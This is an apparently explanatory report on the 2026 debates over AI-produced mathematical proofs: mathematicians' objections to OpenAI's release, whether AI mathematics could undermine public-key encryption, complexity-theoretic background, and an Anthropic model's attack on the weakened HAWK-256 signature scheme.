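OpenAI did best on formal proof and worst on readability and disclosure. The poor writing is partly excusable, because the group wanted significant results out as soon as possible and a week is not long to revise 722 papers. But the group had anticipated this, and wrote that language models could easily make substantial improvements to a first draft and that companies should do this before release instead of leaving it to mathematicians. Lack of time does not excuse withholding most of the prompts, which OpenAI must already have had.

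AGMAI asked for the number of failures and not for their names, so OpenAI's statistics go some way towards meeting the request.

Poor citation is unfair to the people left out and makes the model's ability harder to judge. If a proof depends on an uncredited human idea, readers will think the model more original than it was. Douglas and colleagues, who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills submission, concluded that it did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. They accepted that the proof was correct, so the finding affects only how much of the achievement belongs to the model.

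Those reviewers also got into a dispute over publication, when other scientists objected to their withholding OpenAI's material while they checked it. The physics blog 4gravitons had already suggested that OpenAI went to Gross to get the approval of someone many physicists regard as a pillar of the field. On 25 November the committee defended a short, fixed delay because it lets reviewers publish a proof together with an account of what it establishes. But the committee thought that the people applying such a policy should not set it. It released everything it still held, marked as unassessed, and proposed that a professional society organise an open discussion.

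### Whether a company should do this at all

The strongest opposition came from the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which was then less than a month old. It announced itself on 12 September with the aim of protecting mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". It asks members to commit publicly not to work for AI companies and not to publish AI-generated text. A third, optional commitment is to avoid AI in core mathematical work.

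The day after the release, the communications group of the Association for Human Mathematics wrote in the *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that nobody had asked for this work. The group called publishing over 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the Fields medallists who had signed the September declaration, reposted the statement on his blog.

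Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reports that the association had 1,008 members by 21 October, and that 654 of them had promised to do their research without AI. About a third of the members of the most hostile organisation in mathematics had not made that promise. The figures show that the boycott had support beyond a handful of activists, but not how common these views are in the profession, because anyone can join.

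The association also accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request, but Aaronson wrote that OpenAI had released the results on the group's recommendation. Both are partly right, because AGMAI wanted companies not to produce such results, but to publish quickly any they did produce. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had already solved more than 100 open problems by 21 September, eight days before the recommendations. Withholding those results would not have undone the testing. But work on the manuscripts continued after the request to stop. The one on multiplying tables of numbers is dated 2 October, and two of the others that Aaronson lists are dated 5 October. The model may have found the results earlier, and OpenAI was in any case open about its intention to continue.

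The best argument for the association's position is that problems are valuable for what people discover while working on them. *Mathspocalypse now* (Barker, 2026) quotes Jordana Cepelewicz, the maths editor of *Quanta Magazine*, calling problems "interesting journeys" on which people come up with new tools and connections. If this is right, a company that publishes the answer with an unreadable proof removes the reason to work on the problem and gives little in return. The mathematicians who clean up the papers do so at their own expense, while OpenAI gets the publicity ahead of a planned stock market launch. Students are likely to lose most, since many of them learn to do research by working on a hard but manageable open problem.

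The simplest reply is that an open problem belongs to nobody. Someone who publishes a conjecture invites others to settle it and can't choose who succeeds. This happened to Aaronson in November, when an AI proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. He had cared about it enough to write in 2019 about an attempted proof, which turned out to be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reported the news cheerfully and joked that people should listen to him more because his prediction had been right.

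He acknowledged that something had been lost. Barker quotes him comparing mathematicians to a hunter-gatherer who has spent a lifetime learning to survive in the rainforest, only for a resort hotel with heated pools to open next door. The hotel is a better place to sleep, but it makes survival skills less useful.

OpenAI argued that new results let other people make further progress, and that it has to test its internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. It said it was working towards releasing the model. If a company kept its solutions secret, other people would waste years on problems it had already solved.

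The reply about open problems answers well the complaint that OpenAI took something from the people working on them, but it doesn't address the clean-up or outsiders' lack of access to the model. Releasing readable papers and letting other mathematicians run the same system would have met much of the objection, though probably not for members of the association who want nothing to do with AI companies.

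Many mathematicians took a position between those of the boycotters and OpenAI. Thirty-two of them, from universities, government and industry, met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommended lasting partnerships with AI companies, guided by mathematicians, and the use of formal proof to supplement existing practice. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* describes a Royal Society meeting in London where the Oxford mathematician Ben Green saw the potential for a golden age but warned that "much of what we value is under threat".

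### What they agreed the model could do

Critics and supporters of the release disagreed least about the model's ability. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote cautiously of documents "purporting" to contain solutions, but its objections would apply equally if every proof were correct. AGMAI assumes in its recommendations that a model can produce significant mathematics that the people prompting it do not understand. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, the Dutch mathematicians Brune and van Erven (2026) insist that humans must remain responsible for understanding, but they adopt Tao's description of a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance".

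Three computer scientists also acted on this belief. Before the release, as rumours of an AI proof spread, they rushed to publish their own milestone result on Unique Games, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). Experts also valued the problems. Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years of graduate school on a question that OpenAI's August results addressed. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he wrote of feeling the importance of several problems in that batch "in my bones".

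By late November, the model had exceeded what some experts thought possible in the near future. Proving that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes more than about *n*² steps had seemed almost hopeless. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

The same result showed that experts can be confident and wrong. Over the decades, Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, but it turned out to be 9/4. The October answer to a question about building quantum operations, which he had helped pose in 2007, was also the opposite of what most specialists expected. The majority was right in other cases, including the conjecture with Ambainis and the theorem on randomness and small memories. These are only the examples one blogger found interesting, so they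 don't give an error rate, but confidence that factoring is hard is the same kind of judgement.

Mathematicians made only a limited concession. Aaronson wrote that he and his colleagues, or at least those who cared about solving crisply stated problems, were all "in the same boat". Choosing good questions, inventing concepts and explaining why a theorem is true are different skills, and the October papers did the last of these poorly. This limit gives encryption little protection, because finding a fast way to factor large numbers is a crisply stated problem. An attacker would not need to understand the method, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them together. Nobody could judge from the proofs whether such a method exists.

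## The warnings from cryptographers and finance experts

The starkest warning of October, "We might lose public key cryptography", is anonymous. *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026), published in *Fortune* on 12 October, attributed it to "a prominent cybersecurity expert at Johns Hopkins". Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer with a widely read blog, fits that description, but so do some of his colleagues, and Roberts did not say where the remark came from. The remark includes no probability, date or reason, so it shows little more than that one expert was worried.

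At about the same time, The Information reported in *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* that the release had worried some of the world's leading cryptographers. The outlet tagged the article with Johns Hopkins and with Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who introduced public-key cryptography. The tags do not show what either man thinks, or that either said encryption was in danger.

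Most of the other early commentators worked in cryptocurrency. Roberts quoted a Bitcoin researcher who suggested that holders "calmly begin planning for 'bunker mode'". He also described "Against Cryptographic Doomerism", a post by Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly. The article's headline referred to finance experts, but the finance figures in the article all work in cryptocurrency, and Roberts wrote that the broader financial world still had to recognise the threat.

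The name for these events gained a second meaning within a week. When Aaronson called his blog post of 7 October "The Mathocalypse", he mainly meant the flood of theorems and its effect on people like his wife, who had spent years on one of the problems. By 12 October the word had become "Mathpocalypse", and *Fortune* was using it for a possible danger to encryption. Cawley (2026) also used the word that day in a TechRadar article, *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*

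These warnings began before OpenAI's release on 6 October. AI Frontiers published one on 9 September, and Blockworks' *Can blockchains save the internet?* made a similar case to investors that month. On 3 October, Bryan (2026), in *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?*, compared public-key encryption to "a brick on which the whole world is precariously balanced" and thought that some systems might already be broken. Bryan, who writes as a philosopher, says he is not a number theorist. OpenAI's release then gave people who already held this view hundreds of new examples.

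### What the October papers did not contain

Roberts explained that the papers solve old mathematical problems and do not describe a new way to break into computers, correcting readers who had taken the release for an attack on encryption. Ten days later, in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, Birch (2026) looked for evidence that AI had made progress on the mathematics that protects real systems. He found some, "but not yet where it matters most". RSA, elliptic curves, AES and the post-quantum standards had not been broken.

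Other reports said that the release would bring forward "Q-day", the day when a quantum computer can break common encryption. Roberts rejected this too. The mistake is understandable because several of the papers are about quantum computing. One compares how many times a quantum computer and an ordinary computer that can make random choices must read their input. For some tasks, if the quantum computer needs 10 reads, the ordinary one needs nearly the fourth power of that, or roughly 10,000. Another paper proves that a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently given the right reference table, but it gives no efficient way to make the table. Neither theorem helps engineers build a quantum computer with more qubits or fewer errors.

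In November, after an AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos made the opposite mistake, telling his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson (2026) replied in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that the proof had no effect on Shor's factoring algorithm. Domingos later posted a partial correction.

Better mathematics could still make Q-day come sooner. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein has warned that forecasters commonly ignore advances in algorithms. A more efficient quantum algorithm would let a smaller quantum computer break RSA. This is a reasonable worry about future AI models, but it differs from the claim in the October reports.

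### The argument from past failure

The more careful warnings share an argument with three steps:

1. Encryption rests on problems that people have tried and failed to solve.
2. An AI model now solves problems that people have tried and failed to solve.
3. So people's failure is weaker evidence than it used to be that a problem is hard.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, that no one has proved these problems are hard, though benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, notes informal reasons to expect some of them to stay hard. The record of failed attempts to solve them is also shorter than it looks. People have been factoring numbers for centuries, but the security of bank accounts has depended on the difficulty of factoring only since RSA was invented. In July, Green (2026) wrote in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis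 results* that too few people had studied these problems, "even the older ones like RSA!", for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

The second step is true, but it matters whether the problems are alike. Many of the October results are proofs that a statement is true, while breaking RSA would require a fast method of calculation. The closest comparisons are cases where AI found a faster method than experts thought possible. The most striking of these came three weeks after the release.

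On 26 October Aaronson's students told him that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about the logical-formula problem behind the Unique Games proof. Trying every combination of true and false for *n* unknowns takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods replace the 2 with a smaller number, and the hypothesis was that this number could never get arbitrarily close to 1, so the work would always grow exponentially. Theorists had built many results on that assumption. The model found a method whose running time is roughly *e* to the power *n*/√log *n*, which grows more slowly than any exponential.

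This example supports both sides. Experts had relied on a problem being hard in a precise sense, largely because nobody had found a faster method, and they were wrong. But with a million unknowns, √log *n* is about 3.7, so the exponent falls from a million to about 270,000, and still no computer could ever finish the calculation. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, makes the general point that weakening an assumption does not necessarily break a system built on it.

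There is also some direct evidence that the skill carries over to codebreaking. In *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, the July benchmark, five older models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that already had practical attacks, and between 6 and 12 schemes that had none. Success on these tasks is a poor guide to factoring, though, because they include ciphers and hash functions, and most of the designs came from competitions that weed out weak candidates.

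The third step uses probability. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a fast factoring method is as likely to exist as not, and that if one existed, people would have had a 95% chance of finding it by now. Since they have not found one, she should put the chance that it exists at just under 5%. If the October results persuade her that people would have had only a 70% chance of finding it, she should raise that estimate to 23%. These figures are made up, as any would be, because nobody knows the right ones. The conclusion depends almost entirely on how far the 95% should fall.

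The release does not show how often people miss a solution, because OpenAI chose 4,000 problems that people had already failed to solve. A fair estimate would also have to count the problems that people did solve, and allow for the fact that factoring has had more attention than most problems.

Some of the successes even favour encryption. The Unique Games theorem and November's proof about the permanent each showed that a task is as hard as most experts had believed. A model may settle some old questions by proving that no fast method exists. The argument is therefore a good reason to be less confident in public-key encryption, but it can't be used to calculate how much less.

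### Green's case that the timing is good

Green had already answered part of this argument on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published its attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a cut-down cipher. He wrote that if there was ever a "perfect time" for a powerful new public ability to break codes, this was it. Organisations are already replacing RSA and elliptic curves, and standards bodies are still choosing among some of the candidate replacements. A flaw found now can rule out a candidate before anybody depends on it. In the best case, AI attacks on the surviving problems fail, and cryptographers gain better evidence that those problems are hard.

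In December, Goldwasser (2026) similarly argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. She is a professor at MIT and co-founded a cryptography company.

Green said the argument fails if AI undermines all the hard problems at once, which he thought was a particular danger for public-key systems. The designer of a secret-key cipher can make it as messy as she likes, which Green compared to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. A public-key system needs a tidy mathematical structure with a hidden way for the holder of the secret key to reverse the encryption, and people have found only a handful of such structures. He mentioned "Minicrypt", the theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which secret-key encryption works and public-key encryption is impossible.

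The argument also depends on results being public. Anthropic published its July attacks, so everyone could learn from them, but by December AI companies had reported other discoveries only in private. A government that hears about a flaw can still press for replacements, but outside cryptographers gain no confidence from tests they cannot see, especially the ones that failed.

Green is also unsure that the replacements will last. According to daily.dev, he has bet the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda that ML-KEM-768, a version of the new lattice standard, will break before X25519, a common elliptic-curve method for agreeing keys. The bet runs to the end of 2040, and the main wager is a $5,000 donation to charity. His position is consistent with what he wrote in July, since a flaw in ML-KEM would do less harm during the changeover than after it, though only for organisations that had kept a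 second method running alongside it.

### Those who thought the alarm premature

Qureshi and Birch disagreed with the alarmed experts mostly about urgency. Qureshi put the chance that "everything is totally fine" at 95%. He still wanted blockchains to prepare for the other 5%, which is sensible because that is a large chance of losing the system that protects payments. Birch also advised businesses to find out what cryptography they use and get ready to replace it, but urged them to keep the threat in proportion. He thought faulty code was a more pressing problem than faulty mathematics.

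People who were not alarmed often pointed out that nobody had published a break of anything important. Blockworks said an AI might still make an unexpected conceptual leap on factoring, but saw no sign of this and noted that some mathematicians doubted it would happen soon.

Somebody who had found a break might also hide it. Birch gives the example of the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. British codebreakers read it, and naval intelligence leaked it in a way that made the Mexican telegraph company look like the source, so that Germany would not change its codes. Birch noticed that cryptography was conspicuously missing from OpenAI's release. This omission is consistent with OpenAI having found something and kept it back, but it also has more innocent explanations.

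On 28 November, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, gave a reason to suspect that laboratories were not holding such results. The US agencies issued their statement about private disclosures four days later. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, concluded that the rumours had been partly right, but that people who said encryption had been "cracked" were wrong. He traced some of the panic to a misreading of Aaronson, who had predicted that laboratories were holding "bombshells", some of which would break systems in use. Ben-Sasson (2026), responding as a cryptographer to the December news in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also saw no immediate threat but warned against dismissing the discoveries.

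### How much weight the experts' opinions can bear

Cryptographers know which attacks have been discovered and can check new ones, so they can reliably judge whether the October papers contained an attack. Their training helps them much less in judging whether an undiscovered method exists. Weather forecasters learn by seeing whether it rained, but in October nobody had a record of predicting when AI would break widely used encryption, because it had never publicly happened.

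The closest thing to a track record is experts' past predictions of AI's progress in mathematics. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an August essay on Bruce Schneier's website, said that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", at least for the time being. About two months later, OpenAI published the 372 results. This is a reason to be wary of confident statements about what AI cannot yet do, although one bad forecast does not discredit a field.

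Few of the October opinions were precise enough to be proved wrong. Qureshi's 95% figure, as Roberts reports it, has no date and no definition of "fine". The bet between Green and Valsorda is much more precise because it defines a break, excludes software faults and names its judges, but it may not be settled until 2040. Bernstein (2026) has restated his 2023 estimates that there is a 50% chance of a secret quantum computer breaking RSA with a 2,048-bit modulus by 2029, and a 50% chance of a public one doing so by 2032. These estimates are about quantum computers rather than AI mathematics, and the public may not find out if the first comes true.

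The number of worried experts is also weak evidence that they were right, because they were reacting to the same release and mostly repeating the same argument.

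## What a mathematical advance would have to do to break encryption

To break an encryption system, an attacker needs a method that someone can write down and run, works on the keys people use, and finishes in a reasonable time. Theorists can prove a lot about fast methods without meeting any of these conditions, so even a famous result may not affect a bank's security. A method that theorists find dull could still do great damage.

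### Proving that a method exists

Mathematicians often prove that something exists without finding it. If 55, the modulus in the toy RSA system, were prime, then 2 raised to the power 54 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 55. The remainder is actually 49, so 55 must have smaller factors, but the calculation doesn't show what they are.

Someone might similarly prove that a fast way to factor large numbers exists without showing what it is. In the 1970s Leonid Levin described a program that could, in a sense, make use of such a proof. It runs every possible program side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and checks their answers. If a fast factoring program exists, Levin's program is also fast by theorists' standards. But each extra binary digit in the unknown program doubles Levin's running time. If the unknown program is 1,000 binary digits long, Levin's takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times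 as long as that program would.

A complete method also needs a machine that can run it. In *Cryptopocalypse* (2026), which criticises the alarm over encryption, the computer scientist Ben Recht pointed out that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor showed how a quantum computer could break it. His point is fair for quantum methods, but it doesn't apply to methods that run on ordinary computers.

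A method can be useful to an attacker before anyone proves that it always works. For decades, people used the best factoring method for large numbers without a full proof of how long it takes.

### Every case, and the keys people use

To break RSA, a factoring method has to work on the numbers used in keys, each of which is the product of two enormous primes. Dividing by each of the primes below 100 finds a factor of about 88% of all whole numbers, but it fails on these because they have no factors that small. A method that worked on only one key in 100 would be a weak mathematical result, but an attacker who tried it on a million public keys would break 10,000 of them.

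Cryptographers deliberately choose difficult problems, and they need those problems to be hard in the typical case, not just in the worst case. The cryptographer Daniel Apon illustrated the difference with London pubs in 2025, in a mailing-list thread that Doge Protocol (2023) started, *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* Finding the shortest route through a set of stops is very hard in the worst case, but a good route around the pubs is easy to find because nobody placed them to make touring difficult.

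Apon's comparison explains why an AI model's success at planning routes is poor evidence about encryption. His forecast that learning algorithms would make no real progress on the main lattice problem is a weaker answer to the present worry, because he had in mind a neural network that attacks the problem directly. The models of 2026 do mathematics and can write an ordinary algorithm for someone else to run. Mike Ounsworth came closer in the same thread in 2023, when he expected AI to speed up the discovery of better factoring and lattice methods but not to invalidate existing security proofs.

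For certain lattice systems, theorists have proved that anyone who could break typical keys could also solve the hardest cases of a related lattice problem. These proofs rule out a system in which most keys are easy to break and only a few are hard, but they do not show that the hardest cases of the lattice problem are hard to solve.

### Speed in the limit and speed at real key sizes

Theorists usually compare methods by how the number of steps grows as the input gets longer, ignoring constant multipliers. Suppose one method takes *n*² steps on an input of length *n*, and another takes 1,000 × *n*^1.5. Theorists would call the second method faster because its step count grows more slowly.

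| Length of input (*n*) | First method: *n*² steps | Second method: 1,000 × *n*^1.5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 trillion | 1,000 trillion |

The method that is faster for large *n* is ten times slower at *n* = 10,000 and only catches up at *n* = 1,000,000. It would be 22 times slower at *n* = 2,048, the length in bits of a common RSA modulus.

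Programmers call a method "galactic" if it outperforms other methods only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, writes in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most of AI's new algorithms appear to be galactic, though not all. He gives the October method for multiplying numbers as an example.

The most extreme case is the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. Its limiting formula suggests a large saving on a logical formula with a million unknowns. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien worked out when the saving begins. The better of the paper's two versions of the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ unknowns and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so the algorithm saves nothing on any input that fits in a computer's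 memory.

Methods often improve after their first version, though. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis only a month after the first ones. A simpler method is not necessarily faster, but it is easier to work on. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the constants in Anthropic's lattice research are apparently too large for the method to be practical even on a full-scale quantum computer, but added that constants "can be and very often are improved!" The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow is less hopeful about the method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it would ever beat the technique that practical solvers already use.

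An attack can also break real keys even if the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with key length. In another invented system, the best known attack needs 2^(*n*/2) steps for a key of *n* binary digits. For a 256-digit key that is 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a computer doing a trillion steps a second about ten billion billion years. If someone finds an attack that needs 2^(*n*/4) steps, which is still exponential, the same computer finishes in seven months.

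Longer keys would repair that system, since a 512-digit key brings the work back up to 2¹²⁸ steps. Anything an eavesdropper had recorded under the old keys would still be exposed. If the new attack took only *n*³ steps, doubling the key length would multiply the attacker's work by just eight, so longer keys would not be enough and users would have to replace the whole system.

### Why faster multiplication and VP ≠ VNP break nothing

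Faster multiplication speeds up individual steps of an attack without reducing the number of steps. Even a method twice as fast at practical sizes would at best cut a billion-year calculation to half a billion years. People using encryption would get the same speedup as attackers.

A proof that VP ≠ VNP shows that a calculation is hard, so it doesn't give an attacker an algorithm to run. In Aaronson's comic dialogue *Every call* (2026), a financial newsletter writer confuses VNP with VPN, a virtual private network, and asks whether the proof breaks cryptography. Aaronson replies that it is a step towards proving P ≠ NP, which would for the first time open up the possibility of proving modern cryptography secure.

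The theorem is a limited step, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). It covers only calculations that add and multiply, and ordinary computers may be able to do much more in the same number of steps. A method that works for algebraic formulas can also fail for logical ones. A computer can test whether an algebraic formula always equals zero by plugging in random numbers, because a formula that isn't always zero will hardly ever give zero. Random guesses can't reliably show whether a logical formula is always false. With 100 unknowns, the formula could be true for just one of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the guesses would almost certainly miss it.

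Aaronson wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results, and added that anyone who harped on this did not understand what mathematical progress looks like.

### What P versus NP would settle

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the secret key that matches a public key is in NP, because a computer can quickly test a guessed key. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method exists for every problem in NP, including breaking secret-key ciphers such as AES.

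But the fixed power might be 100. Factoring a 2,048-digit modulus could then take 2,048¹⁰⁰ steps, a number with 332 digits, and nobody's keys would be in danger. If the power and the constant were both small, a proof of P = NP that supplied the method would break nearly all encryption at once.

A proof of P ≠ NP would show that the hardest problems in NP have no fast method. Most theorists doubt that factoring is one of these problems, so someone could still find a fast way to factor. Even one of the hardest problems may have hard cases so rare that nobody would ever generate one as a key. Aaronson therefore calls P ≠ NP necessary but not sufficient for secure cryptography.

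The largest results of the autumn hardly changed Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that it fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then rose to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. He thought a proof of P ≠ NP might come the next day or in a year. Fortnow wrote on the same day that the P versus NP question "remains far out of reach for man or machine."

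Fortnow uses the name "Optiland" for a world in which people get the benefits of P = NP and keep their cryptography. One expected benefit was finding proofs automatically, which AI models now do. In November he asked what P = NP would still let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they could not already do by other methods.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 the theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which problems are hard. He explained them with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who is said to have embarrassed his schoolteacher by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 almost instantly. In the story, the teacher wants revenge, and his chance of getting it depends on which world he lives in.

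| World | What is hard | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Nothing in NP, because P = NP or something nearly as good holds | Nothing: if he can check an answer, Gauss can find it |
| Heuristica | Some problems, but hard cases are difficult to find | Spend about as long finding a hard problem as Gauss spends solving it |
| Pessiland | Typical cases of some problems, but nobody can create them together with their answers | Stump Gauss, but without knowing the answer himself |
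| Minicrypt | Reversing certain calculations, known as one-way functions | Stump Gauss with a problem whose answer he knows |
| Cryptomania | Breaking public-key encryption | Agree on an answer with another pupil, aloud, while Gauss listens and learns nothing |

In the first three worlds, nobody can build the encryption that modern systems rely on. Pessiland has plenty of hard problems, but their hardness may not be "of a kind that lends itself to secure encryption", according to Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* Fortnow, summarising the paper in Computational Complexity (2004), called Pessiland the worst of the five because people there can neither solve hard problems nor use them for encryption. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out at most Algorithmica.

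Impagliazzo also co-proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He joined the group that checked OpenAI's refutation and called the first version completely unreadable, as Xu (2026) reported in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. The refutation does not show which world we live in, because the new method's running time still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

### The September essay's case for Minicrypt

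AI Frontiers' essay of 9 September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, treats Minicrypt as the main danger. Much like Green, it argues that public-key systems need a tidy structure that secret-key ciphers can do without. It quotes Schneier, who once thought that aliens with better mathematics than ours might break public-key systems, but could not imagine all secret-key ciphers being broken because they were "so much nonlinear muddle".

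The essay gives two reasons why AI might play the part of the aliens. First, a laboratory can train a model on codebreaking without people to mark its work, because an attack either recovers the key or it doesn't. The laboratory can also weaken a cipher to make exercises of gradually increasing difficulty. Second, AI could supply far more labour than the field has now. The main archive for cryptography research received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred working on any one kind of post-quantum system.

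These are good reasons to expect AI to find more flaws in particular systems. But extra effort can find a fast method only if one exists. Bas Westerbaan wrote in the 2023 thread that some problems may not have a much faster solution, in which case "even future AI won't make a difference".

The essay goes too far when it gives AI "a real shot" at proving that every relevant public-key algorithm is breakable. Even if RSA, elliptic curves and lattices were all broken, people could still invent other public-key systems. To prove that we live in Minicrypt, a mathematician would have to rule out every public-key system anyone could devise and also prove that one-way functions exist, which would itself prove P ≠ NP.

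The essay's more modest argument does not depend on such a theorem. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can replace their algorithms, people could lose the use of public-key encryption even though secure versions are possible.

### What would still work, and at what cost

Secret-key ciphers and hashes would survive in Minicrypt. So would digital signatures, even though they use a public key, because you can build them from hashes alone. To sign a "yes" or "no", you pick two long random numbers and publish the hash of each. Later you reveal the first number for "yes" or the second for "no", and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published one. A forger would have to reverse the hash. With 256 such pairs you can sign the hash of a whole message, but you can use the pairs only once.

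SLH-DSA refines this idea so that one public key can sign many messages. Its smallest signatures are nearly 8,000 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. Companies could still sign software updates. The essay says cryptocurrencies would also keep working, but Bitcoin would first have to replace ECDSA.

Strangers would lose nearly all ability to agree on a key in public. In the 1970s Ralph Merkle devised a partial substitute. Alice sends Bob a billion small puzzles, each with a different key and label inside. Bob solves one at random and announces its label, so Alice knows which key to use. An eavesdropper has to solve about half the puzzles to find the same one. If each takes a second, that is 16 years of work for one computer but only six days for a thousand. Alice also has to send tens of gigabytes to start a conversation.

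People would have to share keys through a channel they already trusted. Two Signal users could scan a code on each other's phones, but they could no longer contact someone securely by username alone without trusting the company. If a thousand people wanted to talk privately to one another, they would need 499,500 keys. A trusted intermediary would reduce this to a thousand by sharing one key with each person and sending a fresh key to any two who wanted to talk.

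The essay predicts that the web will work this way. You might receive your first key on a physical card, like the SIM card that already holds a secret shared with your phone company. Your browser could look much the same as it does now, including the padlock.

But the intermediary could read everything and forge messages from anyone. Governments could order it to hand over conversations, check ages or cut people off. In the 1990s the US government proposed something similar, the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip whose secret key it would hold. Few people adopted it, partly because they could use public-key encryption instead, which would not be possible in Minicrypt.

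The essay proposes starting now on a safer version that splits the intermediary's job among, for example, five providers in different countries, any three of which could together produce a key. One standard method is to make the key the height where a parabola crosses the vertical axis and give each provider one point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, while two leave every possible key equally likely. No single court or hacker could read the traffic, but users would still have to trust that no three providers were working together against them.

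## Weaknesses in cryptographic schemes that AI models have found

By December 2026, Anthropic's models had broken a small version of a proposed signature scheme and found a theoretical weakness in the kind of lattice behind the new encryption standards. None of the attacks Anthropic published lets anyone read messages or forge signatures on a system in use. However, they are more direct evidence about the danger to encryption than proofs of old conjectures, because the models searched for flaws in cryptography and found some.

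### HAWK

HAWK is a lattice signature scheme whose main advantage was efficiency. Its designers entered it in NIST's competition for additional post-quantum signatures, which opened in 2022, and it passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic then had Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, analyze the scheme. The model found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

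Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. After exchanging messages, both concluded that they had an attack.

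The attack is practical only against HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers had offered as a target. Experts had expected finding a HAWK-256 secret key to take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new attack takes about 2³⁸, 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News reported an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes for Anthropic's code on a server with 96 processor cores. At the same rate, the old attack would have taken about 28,000 years on that server.

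The full-sized versions still can't be broken in practice, because the work grows exponentially with the size of the key. But each key is much weaker than the designers believed. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that finding a HAWK-256 key is essentially no harder than solving a standard lattice problem in 129 dimensions. Doubling the key size would restore the security but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive.

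Green pointed out that anyone can check this result by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys and signs messages. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about it in June, a month before publishing it. HAWK was still a candidate in NIST's process when The Hacker News reported the attack, but Green thought NIST was now very unlikely to standardise it.

No product had to change, since nobody had deployed HAWK. The attack does not work against Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, or against ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Researchers had previously found worse flaws in other candidates at a late stage, such as SIKE.

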